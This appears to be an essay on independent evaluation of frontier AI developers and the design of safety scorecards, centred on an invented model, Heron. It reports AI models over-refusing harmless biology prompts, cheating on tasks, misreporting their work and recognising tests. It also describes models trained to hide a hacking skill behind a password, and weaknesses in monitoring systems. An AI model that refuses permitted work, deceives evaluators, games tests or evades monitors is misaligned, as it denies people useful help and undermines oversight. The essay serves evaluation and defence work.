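acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025).

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

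METR's inside access affected its estimate of acceleration. METR said its figure was higher than the 1.7 reported in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it included models Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also saw informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. It treated these as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little thought and because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do.

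But readers can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

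Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR had studied.

That is a serious reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a second evaluator or a government body that could review it in confidence and report whether it supports METR's conclusions. A second reading would be especially useful because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

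### Evaluators inside the companies

McCandlish described METR's study as separate from the work of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised in September. That work began in October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds access similar to an employee's.

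SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Until then, a favourable review from SecureBio deserves less weight than one from METR, because readers can't be sure Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

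| Evaluator | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Investment planned over five years | More limited than METR's at this early stage | More limited than METR's |
| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Internal data, results for unreleased models, interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Since October 2026 | Similar to internal risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance |
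| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | First phase | Models' internal workings during training | Will publish findings as work proceeds |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Reports to follow |
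| Transluce at OpenAI | First phase | OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Reports to follow |

Six Apollo researchers embedded at OpenAI will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to hide evidence merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Outsiders will find that promise hard to check, because an unfavourable document may also be confidential.

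The terms for conversations with staff are stricter. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers should take a refusal as a warning, though OpenAI might decline because the employee was wrong.

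If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to raise a concern privately would have good reason to stay silent. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

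Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replies that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. The accord required only independent assessments of OpenAI's safety controls, a much easier promise to keep than Altman's.

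### What companies may keep confidential

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate and to keep full editorial control. They want each company to embed several such organisations and let them say where they disagree. They also want evaluators to have the same access as a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff, and to be protected from lawsuits or loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.

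Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which would benefit from more embedded work, although all signed in a personal capacity. Stephen Casper, who led the count of 179 serious findings described earlier, signed the letter and co-wrote the paper on access levels. The field is small, so its calls for greater access are not fully independent of one another.

The Forum and the developers agree that some information should stay secret. The Forum would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, which would cover much of what McCandlish wanted to withhold. But it wants the redaction process to be time-limited and evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board and other privileged oversight bodies. Under these terms, Anthropic could have kept the causes of its acceleration from competitors while its board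 heard METR's full reasoning.

The Forum and Anthropic disagree more about what evaluators may see. The Forum makes exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture because METR works with other developers. Anthropic has already separated METR's embedded team from the rest of METR's staff, including those working with Anthropic on different projects. This separation protects secrets but prevents the team from asking other METR staff to check its work.

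### Why access is not yet evidence

After the companies promised to let evaluators in, Brookings asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. Access helps the public only if evaluators recognise a problem when they see it and can then report it. For a serious problem inside a company,

chance that the public learns of it = (chance that the access covers it) × (chance that evaluators then find it) × (chance that they can publish it).

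Suppose evaluators have a 90% chance of getting the access they need to find a serious problem, a 50% chance of detecting it with that access, and a 60% chance of being able to publish what they find. The public would then learn of 27% of serious problems. Complete access would raise this only to 30%, whereas a 90% chance of detection would raise it to 49%. A finding that evaluators can't publish may still help if the company acts on it, but earlier evidence showed that outsiders can seldom tell whether companies do.

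Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some important material unread.

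Krell's objection applies most strongly to general claims that a company is safe. A small team can still investigate a narrow claim well, and METR produced its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration with fewer than three full-time staff. Small teams can also find specific faults. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week pilot. It is less clear how many of those weaknesses OpenAI would have found by itself.

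### Comparing evaluators' findings with the company's own

Companies could answer that question by letting both groups search for problems separately. Before the evaluators reported, the company would deposit a sealed list of the problems it already knew about with an outside body. The evaluators would read the company's internal reports only after finishing their own search. The overlap between the two lists would then give a rough estimate of how many problems exist:

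total ≈ (number the company found × number the evaluators found) / number both found.

Suppose the company found 40 problems and the evaluators found 20, with 16 on both lists. The company found 80% of the problems the evaluators found, so it probably found about 80% of all problems, which puts the total at about 50. Together the two groups found 44, leaving about six undiscovered. If only five problems were on both lists, the evaluators would have added 15 to the company's list instead of four, but the estimated total would be 160, leaving about 105 undiscovered.

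This method assumes that the groups work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. In practice, both groups will tend to find the obvious problems, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate is therefore better read as a minimum.

Researchers could test whether access itself makes the difference by planting known faults in a test model and its monitoring system. Several teams of similar skill would then search for the faults, some with AL1 access and others working inside the company. If the embedded teams found many more, companies would have little basis for claiming that outside testing is enough. If both groups found about the same share, money would be better spent on improving the tests and giving testers more time than on embedding them.

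Apollo's four claims offer a further check because later events could contradict them. If Apollo accepts the claim that OpenAI's models did not attempt subversion during internal use, OpenAI might later discover an attempt from the same period. Investigators could then establish whether Apollo's evaluators had the relevant records and missed the attempt, or whether the terms of access were too narrow to support the claim.

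## How to build a scorecard that a dangerous model would fail

Careful testing helps the public little if the published summary omits what readers need to spot a dangerous model. Existing scorecards differ widely in what they grade and how they turn findings into a score, and a better design can borrow from several of them.

### What published scorecards grade

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker uses 17 benchmarks to report how well models' safeguards hold and how agents behave. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models for dangerous abilities and tendencies and placed them in green, yellow or red zones. Other scorecards grade companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marks 12 companies' written policies against 65 criteria, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators,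 from risk assessment to governance.

| Scorecard | What it grades | Form of the result | Decision tied to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Models and agents | A separate rate for each benchmark | None |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Models | A coloured zone for each risk | Green: routine release with monitoring. Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspend development or release |
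| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Company policies | A percentage, from 8% to 34% | None |
| Future of Life Institute | Company practices | A letter grade, from F to C+ | None |

Of the four, only the Shanghai laboratory says what should follow from each result, though it had no power over the companies whose models it tested. It also acknowledged that, for biology and chemistry, it was "unable to rule out" that most models belonged in the yellow zone. But its tests ended on 10 July 2025, so its finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

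The grading of company policies is the easiest to check, because readers can see the passage behind each of its 780 scores, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is avoidable. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. However, the graders looked for commitments without judging their quality, so a company could raise its score by making promises it didn't keep.

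The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to reconstruct because the institute averages grades from seven reviewers, who choose their own weights and whose individual grades stay confidential. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. It also warns that the scores don't certify individual models. The index does cover conduct that no model test could measure. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

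A company can also get a low grade in the index because it didn't answer the institute's survey. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and three of the four received an overall F. Some of them may deserve it, but readers would learn more from a separate mark for "no evidence" than from an F that could mean either bad practice or no reply. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit a developer of open models. The objection has some merit for filters and account bans, which a user who downloads the model can get around, but the developer should still test what the model can do without them.

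### How a low figure can mislead

On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against biological misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra has a break rate of 2.9%. That is the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. By the repeated-attempts formula given earlier, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose that 2.9% of attack methods always work on the model and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one method at random and repeats it 100 times has a 2.9% chance of success. Someone who picks a new method each time has about a 95% chance, and someone who learns from each refusal may do better. The single-attempt figure is the same in all three cases. A scorecard should therefore also give the share of attackers who succeed within, say, 15 and 100 tries when they are free to adapt. It should also define success,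 since one harmful answer falls far short of what someone needs to build a weapon.

Even within one scorecard, similar percentages can have different units. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Astra's break rate of 2.9% per attempt would become 36% over 15 attempts if the attempts were independent. The benchmarks test different safeguards, so the converted figures still don't rank the two models.

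Evaluators can measure how much an attack costs, which avoids having to decide what counts as an attempt. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The second result is informative only if the scorecard also reports how much testers spent before they gave up.

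A model can also get a low rate of harmful answers by refusing nearly everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* guards against this by pairing each adversarial prompt with a harmless one and reporting both a risk score and an over-refusal score. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that in late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of hazardous biology prompts but answered only 37.3% of the harmless and borderline ones. A company that saw only the first figure would not know how much useful research its customers were losing.

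A clean record on a single task is weak evidence too. Gray Swan's test of cheating covers 11 environments but runs each variant only five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). A model that cheats in 10% of runs on one variant would still have a 59% chance of five clean runs (0.9⁵).

### A scorecard for an invented model

Heron is an invented model, and all the figures in its scorecard are illustrative. Its developer fixed the thresholds before testing, and outside evaluators finished on 1 December 2026. The scorecard has one row for each kind of danger and is split into two tables here to fit on a page.

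| | Claim tested | Threshold fixed beforehand | Budget and harness | Result with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Heron cannot take over a defended company network by itself | Success in 10% of attempts | 40 attempts of up to 100 million tokens; the best harness that outside engineers could build in a month | 30% (17% to 47%). Fail |
| Biology | Heron does not double novices' success at harmless laboratory work | Twice the success rate with only the internet | 80 novices with Heron and 80 with only the internet, over eight weeks | 1.5 times (0.65 to 3.5). **Cannot tell** |
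| Deception | Heron rarely misreports its work | 0.1% of tasks | 300 scenarios, 20 runs each, in the customers' harness | None in 6,000 runs; at most 0.094% after corrections. Pass |
| Tool use | Hostile text rarely hijacks Heron | 5% of tasks hijacked within 15 attacks | 400 tasks in the customers' harness; attackers free to adapt | 2% (0.9% to 3.9%); at most 4.3% after correction. Pass |

| | Planted dangerous cases caught | Check for evaluation awareness | Tester and access | Expiry date | Decision |
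|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 18 of 20 copies with a hidden hacking skill | 6 successes in 20 attempts with a label revealing the test, 6 in 20 without | Government institute; refusals off, permission to retrain, 20 working days | None: the failure stands until a retest | Full version for vetted defenders only; public version refuses advanced hacking |
| Biology | None planted; such a trial would detect a true doubling about 43% of the time | Signs of awareness in 3% of sampled conversations | University laboratory; refusals and filters off | 1 March 2027 | Act as if the threshold were crossed: filters on, no downloadable version |
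| Deception | 95 of 100 false reports | Heron recognised 40% of runs as tests, and those runs do not count | Non-profit; access to internal activity and training records | 1 March 2027, or any further training | Release, with people checking a sample of real work |
| Tool use | 96 of 100 hijackings | Similar hijack rates with and without signs of awareness | Security company; the version customers will use | 1 February 2027, or any change to the harness | Release; the agent asks before it pays or deletes |

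A row passes only if the whole interval lies below the threshold, and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval contains the threshold, the result is "cannot tell", and the developer must act as it would after a failure. In the biology row, the best estimate is 1.5 times, which is below the threshold of two, but the trial's results are compatible with anything from a hindrance to more than a tripling. A scorecard that gave only the best estimate would have recorded a pass.

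Under this rule, harmless models will often not pass. Suppose Heron made no difference and 10% of each group succeeded. With 80 people per group, the interval for the ratio would typically reach 2.5, so the result would be "cannot tell". Even with exactly equal results, the developer would need about 144 people per group to bring the upper end down to two. But this gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger trial, whereas counting unclear results as passes would reward a small one.

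Evaluators also need to calculate the number of attempts from the threshold. With only 40 attempts at the cyber range, Heron would have had to fail every one to pass, because a single success would have raised the top of the interval to 13%. With a 1% threshold, about 300 straight failures would barely have been enough.

The harness depends on the claim, so the cyber row uses the strongest harness the testers could build, and the tool-use row uses the one customers get. Access also depends on the claim, in line with the AEF-1 standard. The tool-use row should include Heron's completion rate with and without attacks.

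### Planting dangerous cases to find out what a test misses

Laboratories check that a medical test works by including a sample they know to be positive. Evaluators can similarly run their tests on AI models they know to be dangerous. They could use these positive controls to measure the share of dangerous models their tests catch, a figure in Bayes' rule that nobody has measured for developers' current tests.

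For the cyber row, the developer takes a model that can already complete the attack and trains 20 copies to hide the skill unless a password appears in the prompt. The developer mixes these with ordinary copies that lack the skill and gives them all to evaluators who don't have the password or know which copies are which. Without the ordinary copies, an evaluator could catch every copy that hides the skill, and make no mistakes, by calling them all dangerous.

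Heron's evaluators recovered the skill in 18 of the 20 copies, or 90%. In the earlier example, where 20% of models are dangerous, passing a test with that detection rate would lower a model's chance of being dangerous to 2.6%. But with only 20 copies, the true rate could be as low as 68%, and the chance of danger after a pass would then be 7.7%. To show that a test misses fewer than about 5% of hidden skills, evaluators would have to plant about 60 and detect them all. Heron's failure still stands, because the detection rate limits only what evaluators can conclude from a pass.

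In the deception and tool-use rows, evaluators plant bad runs rather than bad models, and count how many the monitor flags. For the deception result, they start from the rule of three, corrected as before for the share of runs that Heron recognised as tests (a), and add a correction for the share of false reports that the monitor catches (c). After n clean runs, the upper bound on the misreporting rate is then about

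3 / [n × (1 − a) × c].

The monitor caught 95 of 100 planted reports, but a cautious evaluator uses the lower end of the confidence interval, 88.7%. Heron recognised 40% of the runs as tests, so only 60% count. The bound is therefore 3 / (6,000 × 0.6 × 0.887), or 0.094%, just under the 0.1% threshold. Without these two corrections it would have been 0.05%. If the monitor had caught only 60 of the 100 reports, the bound would have been at least 0.14%, and the result would have been "cannot tell". The result would also have been "cannot tell" if Heron had recognised 60% of the runs, so this pass depends heavily on how well the evaluators measured awareness.

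The deception row is weaker evidence than 6,000 runs would suggest, because those runs cover only 300 scenarios. Heron could reliably misreport its work in about 1% of such situations and still have a clean record on these 300.

Evaluators can't include a dangerous model in the biology trial without giving novices dangerous help, but they could add a third group that does the same harmless tasks with an expert tutor. If the trial failed to detect the tutor's effect, it would probably have missed a dangerous model's effect too. Heron's developer avoided the expense of adding this group and only calculated the trial's chance of detecting a doubling from 10% to 20%, which was about 43%.

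Planted cases may be easier to find than tendencies that arise on their own, so evaluators should plant cases at several levels of difficulty and report the detection rate for each level.

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark tests models on real phones, databases and networks with their defences in place, instead of on planted flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). Evaluators know roughly how difficult a planted flaw is, but Irregular has to estimate the difficulty of each real target and check its estimate against the results. The advantage of real targets is that models can't succeed by recalling a published answer to a planted puzzle.

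Irregular plants markers, such as an app with a unique name on a phone. A browser should not be able to see which other apps are installed, so if the name turns up in a model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. This lets evaluators give credit for partial success. A complete cyber test would use planted flaws to measure what the test can detect, and real targets to measure what the model can do.

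### Why passes need an expiry date

If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every D months, a result that is m months old is out of date by a factor of

2^(m/D).

At a doubling time of four months, a six-month-old result understates what the newest models can do by a factor of 2.8. The Shanghai laboratory's results, 17 months old in December 2026, would understate it by a factor of about 19. But at the eight-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, the factor for a six-month-old result would be only 1.7.

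The same formula helps to set the date of the next test. If a developer's best model can carry out four-hour attacks and its threshold is 12 hours, the industry's newest models will close the threefold gap in about 6.3 months (4 × log₂3). The developer should test its next model well before then, because progress can come in jumps.

Heron won't gain skills as time passes, but its own results will still go out of date as people find better prompts and build better harnesses, and as the company changes its filters. SecureBio has measured how quickly filters can change by repeatedly running the same 542 biology prompts, which its experts sorted by risk. From early October to early November 2026, the share of hazardous prompts that Grok 4.7 did not refuse rose from 11.5% to about 20%, a change that a system card from launch day would not have shown.

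Changes after release can also improve safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 46% to 74%. In one week, the share of harmless and borderline prompts that Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused almost as many hazardous ones. SecureBio traced these changes to filters outside the models. A scorecard should therefore name the version of the safeguards as well as the model, and a safeguard result should expire after about a month unless somebody repeats the test.

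An expiry date needs a consequence, or developers will let results lapse without doing anything. When a pass expires, the row should change to "cannot tell", and the developer should take the precautions required for that result. For example, if nobody has retested Heron for deception by 1 March, its developer would have to restrict it to work that a person checks. A developer that publishes a model for download can't apply such restrictions later, so the model needs a much wider margin below the threshold at release.

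### Why a good result must not cancel a bad one

Suppose a model scores 90 for safety in each of biology, deception and tool use, but 20 in cyber. Its average is 72.5, which looks respectable, although the model may be able to break into company networks. Giving cyber more weight doesn't solve this. Cyber would need more than 57% of the total weight to pull the average below 50, and the designer would have to know in advance that cyber would be the problem. Even the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low scores, is 62.

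The Future of Life Institute's index shows the effect with real grades. Anthropic received between C+ and B+ in five domains but D+ for existential safety, which concerns the control of very powerful AI. The plain average of all six grades is 2.55, and without existential safety it would be 2.8. The D+ therefore lowers the average by only about a quarter of a point, even though the institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain.

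Evaluators could instead use the worst domain's score as the overall result, which would give the first model 20. But this increases false alarms. If each of four independent tests wrongly fails 5% of safe models, 18.5% of safe models will fail at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). Evaluators could bring the total back to 5% by adjusting each test to fail only 1.3% of safe models, but the tests would then usually miss more of the dangerous ones.

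A scorecard is better with no overall score and with each row tied to its own decision. Heron's failure in cyber leads to restrictions on its hacking skills and leaves the rest of the product alone, so a false alarm does less harm. If a reader insists on a one-line summary, it should give the strictest decision in force, such as "Heron is restricted because of cyber".

Strong refusals can partly make up for dangerous knowledge in the same domain, as the comparison by Bowen and colleagues illustrated, but strong biological safeguards can't make up for a hacking ability.

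In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that also avoids a plain average. It rates cyber jailbreaks from zero to three on the capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, and how easy it is to use and to discover. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the capability gain is a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak that is easy to discover therefore can't earn a high rating if it gives attackers no new capability.

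The draft compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak rated zero in 2028 may give much more dangerous help than one rated zero in 2026. A changing baseline is sensible for deciding which flaw to repair first, but a fixed baseline, like those in some company thresholds, is safer for tracking danger over the years. The Forum advises against relying on the scale yet and is taking comments until 21 December.

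### Costs and objections

Heron's biology row would be by far the most expensive. Hong and colleagues' trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, 160 novices would cost about $2 million, and a third group of 80 with a tutor would add about $1 million. Computing for the other rows is much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra typically needed $429 of computing to solve AISI's hardest range, so forty attempts would cost about $17,000, though building the range took five months. Developers could split the cost of one biology trial, as METR's post suggested. A small company that can't afford a trial can still release a model under the precautions for "cannot tell", but this rule would favour large companies.

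Developers may also train a model to do well on a known test. Evaluators can guard against that by keeping some items private, as Gray Swan does with its benchmarks and Scale AI does with part of Fortress. They can then compare results on public and private items of equal difficulty. If a model refused 95% of 500 public prompts but only 80% of 500 private ones, the 15-point gap would be far too large to be chance, since sampling error would account for only about four points. Private items don't stay private forever, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to the developer's servers. Evaluators therefore need a promise that the developer won't keep the items or train on them, and a supply of new items.

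Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't find faulty questions in a test they have never seen. OpenAI's audits found many broken tasks even in a public benchmark. A second evaluator could inspect the private items in confidence, and the first could publish them after it stops using them. The first evaluator could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the set on the day of the test, to prove later that nobody had swapped the items.

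There is much less reason to keep the rules secret than the tests. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House has a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but decided not to release it. Some of its tests may well need to stay secret, but if the thresholds and the decisions tied to them are secret too, the public can't tell whether a model failed, or whether officials moved a threshold after seeing the result.

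Scores can also help attackers choose which model to attack. FAR.AI's leaderboard lists two models that anyone with $300 and the right skills could break. But a determined attacker could find this out for about the same money, while most customers have neither the skills nor a reason to test the models themselves. Evaluators can limit the harm by giving the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to repair a flaw before they publish the score, and by leaving out the attack method. They should immediately publish any decision to restrict the model, since customers need to know about it and attackers learn little from it about how to get in.
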